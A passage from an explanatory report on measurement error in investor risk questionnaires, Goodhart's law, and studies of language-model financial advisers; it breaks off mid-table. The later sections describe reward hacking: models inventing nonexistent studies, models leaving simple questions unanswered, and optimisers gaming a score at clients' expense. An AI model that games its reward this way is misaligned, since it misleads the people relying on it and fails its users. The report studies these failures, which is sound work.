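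Suppose the facts predict an answer of 2 on the four-level scale and the client picks 4, the boldest. The estimate is 2 + 0.33 × (4 − 2), or about 2.7. An adviser who knew nothing else about the client would replace *m* with the average answer and use the reliability, 0.47, as the weight. Knowing more facts lowers the weight because those facts already supply some of the information in the answer.

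The figure of 0.33 is approximate. With a reliability of 0.57, the weight would be 0.46. Bakshi and colleagues also treated the four answers as rough divisions of a continuous scale, which gave 0.40. If clients with less education tend to misread the question in the same direction, the facts also predict some of the error, and the formula gives the wrong weight. But all these figures are well below 1, which is in effect the weight at the three German services where a question about attitude to risk explained all the variation in the recommended stock share.

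Random error also causes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which clients in the top band are on average less risk-tolerant than they scored. Suppose 200 of a firm's clients belong in its fourth band and 50 in its fifth, the highest. One client in ten scores a band too high and one in ten a band too low, except that nobody can score above the fifth. The top band loses 5 of its 50 clients and gains 20 from the band below, leaving it with 65, nearly a third of whom don't belong there. Errors are equally likely in both directions, but many more clients can move into the top band by mistake than can move out of it. Discounting the scores corrects for this on average.

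### What an error costs

The standard portfolio formula gives the stock share that maximises expected return minus a penalty for risk. If *w* is the share the client actually holds and *w\** is the best one, the difference costs the client:

*cost = 0.5 × risk aversion × variance × (w − w\*)²*

Suppose a client's true risk aversion is 6, and stocks are expected to earn 5% a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility (standard deviation) of 18%. The client should hold 26% in stocks. If the adviser concludes from the questionnaire that the client's risk aversion is 3, the client will hold 51% instead. The formula gives a cost of 0.5 × 6 × 0.0324 × 0.257², or about 0.64% of the portfolio a year.

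The client won't see this loss on a statement. On average they will earn about 1.3% a year more than with the right portfolio, but the extra return doesn't make up for the extra risk. In this model, a client who holds double the right share of stocks is no better off than if they held none. If the opposite mistake is made and a 3 is read as a 6, the loss is half as large, 0.32% a year, because that client minds risk half as much.

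Small errors do little harm because the loss in the formula grows with the square of the error. For the client with a risk aversion of 6, being 10 percentage points away from the right share costs only about 0.1% a year. Firms should therefore worry most about large misreadings, which aren't rare. Language-model advisers moved the stock share by an average of 24 to 35 points for panel households whose risk answer had changed. The formula also leaves out some of the damage, since someone who holds too much in stocks may panic and sell after a fall.

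The table applies the same squaring to compare different ways of using an answer. It gives the average squared error in the adviser's estimate of attitude, as a share of the variance in answers, when *R²* is 0.21.

| How the adviser sets the estimate | Reliability 0.47 | Reliability 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer exactly | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Use the average attitude for everyone | 0.47 | 0.57 |
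| Use the facts alone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Combine the facts with the discounted answer | 0.17 | 0.20 |

If the reliability is 0.47, an adviser who follows the answer exactly does slightly worse than one who ignores it and assumes that every client has average willingness. At 0.57 the order reverses, so which adviser does better depends on how much of the change during the crisis was real. In both cases the discounted answer does best, with less than half the error of following the answer exactly. It also clearly beats using the facts alone, so the question is still worth asking. These figures assume that the right stock share rises in a straight line with attitude, and they leave out capacity, which should limit the portfolio under any of the four methods.

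### Asking more questions, and asking again

A firm can reduce error by asking several questions and averaging the answers. If the questions are parallel, meaning that they measure the same attitude equally well and have unrelated errors, averaging *k* of them leaves the attitude unchanged and divides the variance of the error by *k*. The reliability of the average follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

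*reliability of k questions = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

Three parallel questions with a reliability of 0.47 each would together have a combined reliability of 0.73, just above Grable's minimum. With the same facts about the client, the weight on the answers would rise from 0.33 to about 0.60. Ten such questions would reach a reliability of 0.90.

Real questions are rarely this reliable. Grable cites a 15-question scale with a reliability of only 0.71, which would need another ten questions to reach 0.80. By the same formula, its questions had an average reliability of about 0.14.

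Some questionnaires are more consistent. In *Attitude to Risk Questionnaire Due Diligence*, Brooks, Hillenbrand and Money (2024) describe the 15-question form they developed for Dynamic Planner, which supplies software to British financial advisers. They surveyed 852 people with a 23-question draft and report a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions agree, of 0.896. The Spearman–Brown formula suggests that cutting the draft to 15 questions would lower this to about 0.85. The software also flags forms with too many middle answers, or with one answer that conflicts with the rest, so that the adviser can discuss them with the client.

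Cronbach's alpha doesn't capture errors that affect all of a client's answers in one sitting. If a client is in an unusually bold mood that day, the answers will agree with each other but still be too high, and only a retest would reveal the error. Questionnaires also have to be short, because long forms bore people and the advisers whom Brooks and colleagues consulted wanted this part of a meeting to take no more than 10 to 15 minutes.

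Games that test how clients behave with real money are much less reliable than questionnaires. Bagaïni and colleagues put their average reliability at 0.25. They also found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures of risk preference, so a firm that combined very different kinds of question might be averaging different things. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor with a retest correlation of 0.85 from a battery of measures that took participants a whole day to complete. But that factor covers risk-taking in general, including behaviour such as smoking, and financial risk-taking also had a separate factor.

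For existing clients, an easier option is to average past answers. The average of two answers from different years would have a reliability of 0.64 if the client's attitude hadn't changed. The Chinese robo-adviser whose clients retake its questionnaire every two years could do this without asking anything new. But a real change in attitude would count for only half at first. Firms should average only the answers about willingness, because a client who has just lost their job has less capacity for loss now, whatever they earned two years ago.

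### When clients react to the market

Averaging works when errors are unrelated, but a market crash can frighten people and affect all their answers at once, so a longer form wouldn't help much then. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, study this problem with a mathematical model of a robo-adviser that keeps a running estimate of a client's risk aversion. Between contacts, the robo-adviser updates its estimate for the passage of time, market returns and the state of the economy. It learns about personal changes, such as a fall in income, only when it asks the client. But the client overreacts to recent returns, reporting too little risk aversion after a good run and too much after a bad one.

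If the robo-adviser questions the client often, its information is fresh but heavily influenced by the latest market moves. If it waits longer, good and bad returns can average out, but it may miss a change in the client's life. Capponi and colleagues show that, for a given amount of bias, one frequency of contact minimises the gap between the client's actual and estimated risk aversion. This frequency is lower for clients who react strongly to the market and higher for those whose circumstances change quickly. The researchers compare this with Wealthfront's policy, which allows one change of risk score a month and encourages clients who attempt more than three in a year to try another manager.

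The result is theoretical. A real firm doesn't know a client's actual risk aversion, so it can't calculate the best frequency directly. It could approximate it by asking about attitude to risk on fixed dates, and about jobs, children and house purchases whenever they come up.

Even when a client's attitude to risk has really changed, it is not clear that an adviser should follow the change. Capponi and colleagues' model assumes, in line with earlier research, that stocks offer a better return for their risk during recessions, just when clients tend to want fewer of them. An adviser who cuts the stock share at such times does what the client wants but lowers the portfolio's return relative to its risk. As a compromise, Capponi and colleagues suggest keeping the portfolio's proportions fixed through the business cycle.

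### Whether discounting overrides the client

Bakshi and colleagues raise an objection to their own formula. An adviser can check a client's income, but the client is the best authority on their own willingness to take risk, so discounting their answer may look like overruling them on the one matter that is theirs to decide.

The objection is weak against averaging a client's own answers, because the estimate still comes entirely from what the client said. It is much stronger against moving the estimate towards *m*, which comes from other people's answers. Two clients who both refuse all risk could then get different estimates because one is 30 and the other is 70.

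Discounting also reduces the average error across clients but increases it for unusual ones. Suppose the prediction from the facts is 2.4 for a client whose true attitude is 1, the most cautious level. Each time the client truthfully answers 1, the formula gives an estimate of about 1.9. If the firm uses only the latest answer, asking again will never correct the error.

Bakshi and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they told language models that answers to the risk question were unreliable. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. This was cruder than the formula, because the models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio instead of towards what each client's circumstances predicted.

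The cost formula suggests that overriding real caution is worse than believing a mistaken cautious answer. With the same return and volatility as before, a client whose right stock share is 4% would lose the equivalent of about 2% a year by holding 22%, while a client whose right share is 22% would lose only about 0.4% by holding 4%. The 2% figure assumes a risk aversion of about 39, which is far too high for the formula's exact numbers to be reliable, but the asymmetry is still a good reason to discount bold answers more than cautious ones. Like the lower-of rule, this would leave some clients with less in stocks than they would like.

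A better remedy, where the firm can manage it, is to ask the client about a surprising answer. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with seven language models and scripted replies. When a client's answer had moved one level by mistake, models that gave advice at once changed the stock share by an average of 33.5 points. When the models first asked about the change and the client corrected the answer, the difference fell to 1.9 points. When the client confirmed that the change was deliberate, the models followed it in full. Real clients won't always reply so clearly, and some may not know why they answered differently. If a firm still discounts an answer, Bakshi and colleagues recommend that it do so in a separate calculation that staff can check, and that it be able to explain the discount to the client.

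## What happens when an AI system is optimised against the score

A fixed-rule robo-adviser passes the error in a client's score on to the portfolio. A system that searches for the option that scores best can make the error worse, because an option can score well through an error in its favour. How much worse depends on the options available, how hard the system searches and how large the errors can get.

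### Where the score enters the objective

The mildest use of a risk score is to train a model to predict it from clients' details. When clients with the same details give different answers, the model learns to predict roughly their average score, which removes some random error but keeps any error that is correlated with those details.

The score can also be part of a reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number for each and adjusts itself to earn higher numbers. Li, Gu and Ding (2025), in *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender*, describe a system in which a language model infers a risk profile from conversation with the client, and another component learns to choose the portfolio. The reward has three parts:

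*reward = α × return − β × risk + η × similarity of the portfolio to the inferred profile*

The weights α, β and η set how much each part counts. Training pushes the portfolio towards the profile the language model inferred, whether or not that profile fits the client.

A firm that mainly wants revenue could make the score a constraint instead, and maximise fees as long as the portfolio stays within the client's band. Suppose the band allows any fund with a volatility of up to 10%, and the eligible funds charge between 0.1% and 2% a year. The system will pick the 2% funds unless something else in the objective stops it. A more accurate score wouldn't prevent this, because the score doesn't account for fees.

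Finally, developers who use the score only to evaluate finished systems still optimise against it if they build 20 versions and release the one that agrees best with the score. Li and colleagues' system uses the inferred profile for both reward and evaluation. Its "User Alignment Score" of 0.89 measures how closely the recommendations match the risk tolerance and goals that the language model extracted. If the model mistakes a cautious client for a risk-tolerant one, a high-risk portfolio will do well in both training and testing.

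### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a system ranks 100 candidate portfolios for a client, and for each one:

*proxy = true value + error*

True value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is their sum, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average proxy score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average. The winner's average true value is therefore only about 1.77, compared with 0 for an average candidate.

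Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that when the true value and the error are both normal with a mean of zero, the expected true value is the proxy score multiplied by *var(true value) / (var(true value) + var(error))*. This fraction is the proxy's reliability, which also determines how far to discount a client's answer.

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
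|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it is fairly harmless. The winner is worse than it looks, but searching through more candidates still helps the client. The firm makes a mistake only if it believes the 3.55, for example by taking more risk because of it.

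### When a few errors are very large

The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a system chooses from 10,000 portfolios whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The proxy equals the true value except in ten randomly selected portfolios, where a fault in the price data adds 100 points to the proxy. Across all 10,000, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.67, close to the 0.71 of the normal example.

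| Portfolios selected by proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 5,000 | 7.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 9.5 |
| Top 100 | 9.5 |
| Top 20 | 7.5 |
| Top 10 | 5.0 |

Moderate selection works well, but the ten highest-scoring portfolios are exactly the ten with faulty data, and on average they are no better than portfolios picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general version. They model the measure as *M = G + ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* (xi) is an error mostly independent of the goal. With normal errors, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top scorers fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution, the average value of *G* among the selected candidates first rises and then falls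 back to the average for all candidates. Once the threshold is far above the goal's maximum, only a huge error can get a candidate over it, and huge errors are almost as likely for bad candidates as for good ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when a measure's errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, choosing fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. These limits would be far too strict for normally distributed errors, so a firm needs to know how common very large errors are as well as how accurate the proxy is on average.

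Errors in the risk score itself can't be heavy-tailed, because if totals run from 5 to 25, no score can be more than 20 points out. But the harm a portfolio can do to a client has no comparable limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, in an argument they call speculative, that a measure may have no extreme values even though the goal has a long tail of very bad ones. Since the error is the measure minus the goal, an ordinary score for a disastrous portfolio is a very large error.

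In that case the error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for this. It introduces the error through *G = M + ξ*, which reverses its sign, but its results use *M = G + ξ* as before. It also redefines "strong". El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong if the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong if the goal falls to its minimum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and benign if the goal keeps rising towards its maximum even though the correlation disappears. The best-of-100 example is benign in this sense.

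In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal can't go below zero, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal is close to zero. For a high threshold *m*, the expected goal among the selected candidates is roughly *(η/m)^(b−1)*, where *η* sets the scale of the errors and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. With *b* = 4, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to an eighth. These errors lead the client to the worst candidate, whereas independent errors at worst lead to an average one. Surprisingly, the expected goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the link between error and goal can matter more than how heavy the tail is.

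### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also fail without random error, because it is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and would like more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. The system's objective includes only some of the attributes. If the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because reducing it further would always free up resources for the attributes in the objective.

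Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content, which is easy to adapt to investment advice. Suppose a client values expected return, fit with the risk band, access to cash and diversification equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Return and fit start at 1 each, and cash and diversification at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system's objective includes only return and fit. As the system raises them, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. If it continues, return and fit reach 7.1, the other two fall to zero and the total drops to 14.1. The client is then worse off than at the start, although the objective improved at every step.

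Under the theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large whichever attributes the objective leaves out, if two main conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Whether it can depends on the client. Someone about to buy a house will certainly notice if their portfolio is locked up for five years, but someone with plenty of cash elsewhere may barely notice.

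For example, a client might have 60,000 saved for a house deposit due in eight months. The questionnaire puts them in a cautious band, which allows a reported volatility of up to 6%. The system earns one reward for staying in the band and another for expected return. Cash is expected to return 2%, short-term bonds 3% and an unlisted property fund 6%.

The property fund's buildings rarely change hands, so its price comes from valuers, who tend to adjust their last figure gradually. Suppose each quarter's reported return is 25% of the true return plus 75% of the previous reported return. If true returns are unrelated from one quarter to the next, the reported variance is 0.25 / (2 − 0.25), or one-seventh, of the true variance. A fund with a true volatility of 15% would report about 5.7%, just inside the cautious band.

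The system therefore puts all 60,000 into the property fund. Eight months later the client asks for the money, but the fund pays out no more than 5% of a holding each quarter. The client gets 3,000 and has to sell the rest to another investor at, say, a 20% discount. Ignoring any growth, the sale brings in 45,600, which leaves the client 11,400 short of the original 60,000. The reported volatility never left the band, so the system would have earned its full reward for matching throughout.

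A fixed table that put every cautious client into short-term bonds would also have ignored the deposit, but the client could have sold the bonds within days. Among ordinary listed funds, reported volatility is a reasonable guide to risk. Once private assets are included, a search for high returns and low reported volatility favours the assets whose reported volatility most understates their risk.

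Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to require the system to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. For this client, it would be enough to require that money needed within a year stay in assets that can be sold within a week. The second is for a person to update the objective regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the person checks. The hard part of both remedies is that someone has to notice what the objective leaves out.

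### Raising the score without changing the client

An optimiser that controls the questionnaire can raise the score directly. Suppose a firm lets software test different wordings and keep whichever leads clients to invest the most. One version of a question asks, "What would you do if your investments lost 20% in a year?" Another first says that markets have always recovered, then asks about a "temporary dip" of 20%. The software shows each version to 5,000 randomly assigned people, and the second raises the average score by two points.

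Because clients were assigned at random, the two groups should have almost the same savings, debts and attitudes on average, so the extra two points come from the wording. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the new wording raises the score without making anyone more willing or better able to bear a loss. It can happen without anyone at the firm intending it, since the software only had to keep the version that performed best. The firm could detect the problem from the same experiment, because a change in wording alone should not raise the scores of a random half of its clients.

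A system that changes what clients actually want is harder to judge. *Agentic AI* points out that clients also take cues about what kind of investor they are from a questionnaire's sliders, projections and default allocations. *PreFER* (2026) describes a robo-adviser that recommends an investment, uses the client's feedback to update its estimate of their risk aversion, and repeats this until the client is satisfied. One aim is to help clients understand their attitude to risk. But if each recommendation also shifts the client's next reply, the estimate may partly reflect the system's own influence.

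El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated this kind of feedback loop with content recommendations. The simulated user's replies reflected both a fixed preference and whatever the algorithm had already shown them. They tried 100,000 settings of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how easily the user's stated preference would shift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, yet the setting that scored highest on it achieved a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available. This is a toy model and not evidence about investors, but it shows that optimising a measure can produce a poor result even when the measure correlates strongly with the true goal on average.

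### How evaluations define success

Nobody can observe true suitability, so researchers have to test AI advisers against a proxy. Hens and Nordlie (2024), in *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, used bankers' judgement. Just under 50 employees of a Swiss bank rated ten written client cases on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard rated the same cases 16 times each in late 2023. For half of the cases, the chatbots' ratings did not differ statistically significantly from the bankers'.

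Hens and Nordlie also estimated what the differences would cost. They translated each rating into a stock share, from 0% for a rating of 1 to 100% for a 5, and assumed that the bankers' average was right. The median loss was equivalent to 0.11% a year for ChatGPT and 0.12% for Bard, although one of Bard's ratings would have cost 3.12%. The models are now old, but the benchmark's problems would apply equally to new ones. The bankers disagreed so much that their ratings for two clients covered the whole scale. Averaging removes much of the random disagreement, but not errors that most of the bankers share.

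One of those two clients was a 23-year-old engineering student with 50,000 francs, who was willing to take risks and wanted to put 80,000 into a start-up after graduating. The bankers' average rating was 3.2, or 55% in stocks. Both chatbots averaged 4.4, or 85%, apparently because they treated a young client as having a long time horizon. Under Hens and Nordlie's assumptions, moving from 55% to 85% costs about 0.41% a year. A chatbot rating of 2 would be equally far below the bankers' average and would get the same penalty.

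Now suppose the right rating was 2, because the student will need the money so soon. The cautious chatbot would be exactly right, while the 85% portfolio would cost 3.6% a year and the bankers' own choice 0.9%. The evaluation would still give both chatbots a loss of 0.41%. The reason is simple arithmetic:

*advice − target = (advice − proxy) + (proxy − target)*

Comparing advice with a proxy for suitability measures only how closely the two match. A system that copies the proxy exactly gets a perfect score however poorly the proxy reflects what suits the client, and a system that corrects one of the proxy's mistakes gets a lower score.

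Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, ran a much larger test with a less independent benchmark. They wrote 1,720 client profiles with 16 features each and asked eight models to rate each client's risk appetite. The "ideal" ratings came from the researchers' own points system, whose totals range from −14 to 28. All eight models rated the most cautious group above the "ideal", by an average of 7.0 to 12.7 points depending on the model.

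The points system has the same weakness as any single total. A horizon of more than 15 years adds two points and a shorter one adds none, so needing the money in eight months lowers the total by at most two points on a 42-point range. Having no emergency fund subtracts one point, while putting more than half of your liquid assets into investments adds two. A model that treated the eight-month deadline as decisive would therefore look inaccurate. Chawla and colleagues also used one ideal rating for each group. The cautious group's totals ran from −14 to 5, but the ideal rating for every client in it was −5, so a model that exactly reproduced a client's total of 4 would be nine points off. The study is more informative about consistency, because it varied clients' names and countries, and checking whether those changes affect a model's ratings doesn't require the points system.

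*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) uses a similar benchmark. Participants played investors with preset profiles, talked to a language-model adviser and then ranked a set of assets. The study measured success by agreement with an expert's ranking based on the same profile. An expert who sees the whole profile is probably a better judge than a points total, but this comparison still can't detect a mistake in the expert's ranking.

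No published study seems to have trained an adviser to match a client questionnaire score and then measured the harm to clients. In the closest study, *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at the software company Intuit to recommend ways for a business to raise its gross profit. Another language model set the training reward by judging each recommendation on ten criteria, such as whether it cited a specific number, and gave zero to anything likely to cause serious harm. The researchers then matched recommendations to types of action in past company records and estimated how much those actions had affected profit growth.

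Training on the judge's score raised the estimated effect on profit growth from 1.70 to 2.28 percentage points, so optimising a proxy helped in this case. But the judge's scores were a poor guide to estimated profit for the other models. The untrained model came last of six on the judge's criteria and second on estimated profit, while Claude Opus 4.5, which also served as the judge, came third on the criteria and last on profit. The profit figures are estimates from past records, not results from businesses that followed the advice, but they provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge, and everyone agrees on what profit is for a business.

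### Stopping early and limiting the search

Research on language models shows more clearly how the damage develops. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of taking this too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in their place as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell.

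For best-of-*n* selection, in which a system generates *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, they fitted this curve:

*gold score = d(α − βd)*, where *d² = log n − (n − 1)/n*

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the system from its original behaviour, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d = α/2β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. But *d* grows very slowly with the number of candidates, *n*. If the score peaked at 100 candidates, losing the whole gain would take about five million. If investment advice behaved similarly, choosing among a few dozen model portfolios would probably do little damage of this kind. Reinforcement learning would be the greater concern because it can keep moving the system with every step.

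Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always reduce the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained systems on proxy rewards in small simulated environments, and the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They also devised a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. The rule requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, and it may stop training before the true reward has improved as much as it could.

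Developers more often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early, without improving the trade-off between drift and quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small models with such a penalty. True quality levelled off instead of collapsing, but by the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy had no matching gain in true quality. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as developers loosen the penalty.

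Wang and colleagues also show that the harm depends on what the proxy rewards. Neither of their two reward models checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. An AI adviser trained against a risk score would probably develop faults specific to that score, so a firm couldn't rely on a list of faults from other systems to know what to look for.

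Most methods for detecting over-optimisation need some measure of true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to set how strongly to select on the proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns legal AI, tracks the correlation between these scores during training and treats a fall towards zero as a warning. A firm that has only risk scores cannot use either method. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, mentions a warning sign inside the model, a rapid loss of energy in its final layer, but a firm would still have to show that this loss accompanies bad advice.

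Expert review is probably the best available substitute. Wang and colleagues checked some of their models' answers during training, replaced the proxy reward with the gold score for those answers, and added a penalty if the proxy had scored an answer much too high. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Random checks were as efficient as checks on suspicious answers, and checking suspicious answers may have taught the models to stay just below the threshold for a check.

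A financial firm could similarly have experienced advisers review a random sample of recommendations. The advisers should see the client's full circumstances but not the risk score, because they may simply agree with it. Judging by the Swiss bankers, each case would need several reviewers. The firm can also set limits that don't require measuring suitability, such as restricting the system to an approved list of funds, capping fees, and preventing the system from changing the questionnaire's wording.

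## How language-model advisers use the stated risk answer

A language-model adviser has no scoring table to inspect, so researchers have to infer what drives its advice by comparing the portfolios it recommends for many different client descriptions. Two studies from 2026 did this, one by varying every detail about invented clients and the other by changing only the risk answers of real households. In both, the recommended share of stocks depended heavily on clients' stated willingness to take risk.

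### One thousand invented clients

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) created 1,000 client profiles specifying characteristics such as age, income, savings, debt, dependants, investment experience and timeline, along with a stated risk tolerance from conservative to aggressive. Among real people, age, income and savings tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them an adviser is responding to. Ross and Lo therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics nearly unrelated, but also produces some unlikely people, such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings.

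Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) acted as the financial advisers. They chose from 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and decided what percentage to put in each. Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each class, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the allocation from the client's profile, and used it to estimate how much weight each characteristic carried. They summarised the weights with a measure called feature concentration:

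*feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²*

Here *s₁* to *sₖ* are the weights of the *k* characteristics, and the weights add up to 1. The measure is 1/*k* if every characteristic counts equally and 1 if only one counts. For example, a weight of 0.88 on one characteristic and 0.04 on each of three others gives 0.78. The measure was also 0.78 for GPT-4o's stock allocations, where stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight. The measure is informative only if the fitted model predicts the advice well, and the model for these allocations explained 88% of the variation.

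| Weight of stated risk tolerance | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |

For some products, other facts about the client mattered more than the stated risk answer. All four models based their use of tax-advantaged accounts mainly on whether the client was saving for education, which makes sense because the menu included a college savings plan. GPT-5.4 based the amount of cash mainly on the client's liquid assets.

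A high weight on risk tolerance doesn't prove that an adviser ignores everything else. Suppose an adviser correctly puts no stocks in the portfolios of the 2% of clients who need their money within a year, and gives everyone else 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in stocks depending on risk tolerance, with equal numbers of clients at each level. Risk tolerance would still account for about 89% of the variation in stock allocations, because so few clients need their money that soon.

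But about a quarter of the clients in Ross and Lo's sample had a short timeline of one to five years. If the adviser in the example had halved the stock share for a quarter of its clients, risk tolerance would have accounted for only about three-quarters of the variation. GPT-4o's 88% therefore suggests that it adjusted very little for when clients needed the money. GPT-5.4's 55% is consistent with a much larger adjustment.

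Ross and Lo also tested the models with web search, to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. They made searching compulsory because the models didn't search when it was optional. With search, the weight GPT-4o gave to risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% for cash and savings, but only from 88% to 81% for stocks. In GPT-5.4 Mini, the weight for stocks rose. Ross and Lo report in their main text that feature concentration for GPT-4o's stock allocations increased by 16%, but this contradicts the weights in their appendix. With a top weight of 81%, feature concentration can't exceed 0.69, which is lower than the 0.78 measured without search.

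Searching led all four models to diversify more, but made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next. Two language models from other companies compared GPT-5.4's explanations written with and without search, and judged the search version more thorough 83% of the time. Yet the weight of risk tolerance on GPT-5.4's stock allocations barely changed. A thorough explanation is therefore poor evidence that an adviser has used more of the client's circumstances.

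OpenAI has since released newer models, and figures like 88% probably go out of date quickly, given the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The method stays useful for longer because anyone can apply it to a new model without deciding what the right portfolio is.

### Whether following the client's answer is a fault

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They asked 32 language models for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found that the models could generally give suitable advice that took important investor characteristics into account. Ross and Lo see the same dependence on stated risk tolerance in those results. They say Fieberg and colleagues treat it as broadly appropriate because, in portfolio theory, people who are more willing to take risk should hold more in risky assets.

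Ross and Lo object that stated risk tolerance is a noisy measure of a client's real preferences, so advice can match the stated answer and still be wrong for the client. They also object that suitability depends on risk capacity, which can't be inferred from a client's willingness to take risk.

The studies disagree partly because they could detect different things. Fieberg and colleagues' profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, so their test could show whether clients willing to take more risk got riskier portfolios, but not whether a model would notice that a client had large debts or needed the money soon. An earlier study by Fieberg and Hornuf had already given some reason for concern about timing. It found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected risk tolerance and risk capacity but were "rather insensitive" to the investment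 horizon.

Portfolio theory supports each side under different conditions. In the standard formula, risk aversion is the only input that depends on the client, so it should determine the whole portfolio if clients differ in nothing else. When the formula includes future earnings, the ratio of those earnings to savings also matters, and this ratio varied enormously in Ross and Lo's sample. An 88% weight on risk tolerance is therefore hard to defend for such clients.

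*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, supports Ross and Lo on this point. It poses the same portfolio problem to leading models for 21 countries, using each country's own language. The advice was nearly the same everywhere, although the explanations mentioned local conditions. The models also did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it.

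### The same household with two answers

Ross and Lo's method shows which characteristics matter across many clients. Bakshi and colleagues tested how the advice changes when one client answers the risk question differently on another day. They used 800 real households from the American panel, each of which had answered the same question in 2007 and 2009. Each prompt contained the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, followed by the risk question, one of the two answers, and a request for the percentage of the financial assets that should be in stocks. They kept the other details at their 2007 values, so any systematic difference in the advice came from the answer.

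Seven models from five companies gave this advice in October 2026. The swing is the average size of the change in the recommended stock share, whether up or down. Bakshi and colleagues sent the same prompts twice for 200 of the households to check how much of the swing was random variation in the models' replies.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing, changed answers only | Change when the same prompt was repeated |
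|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
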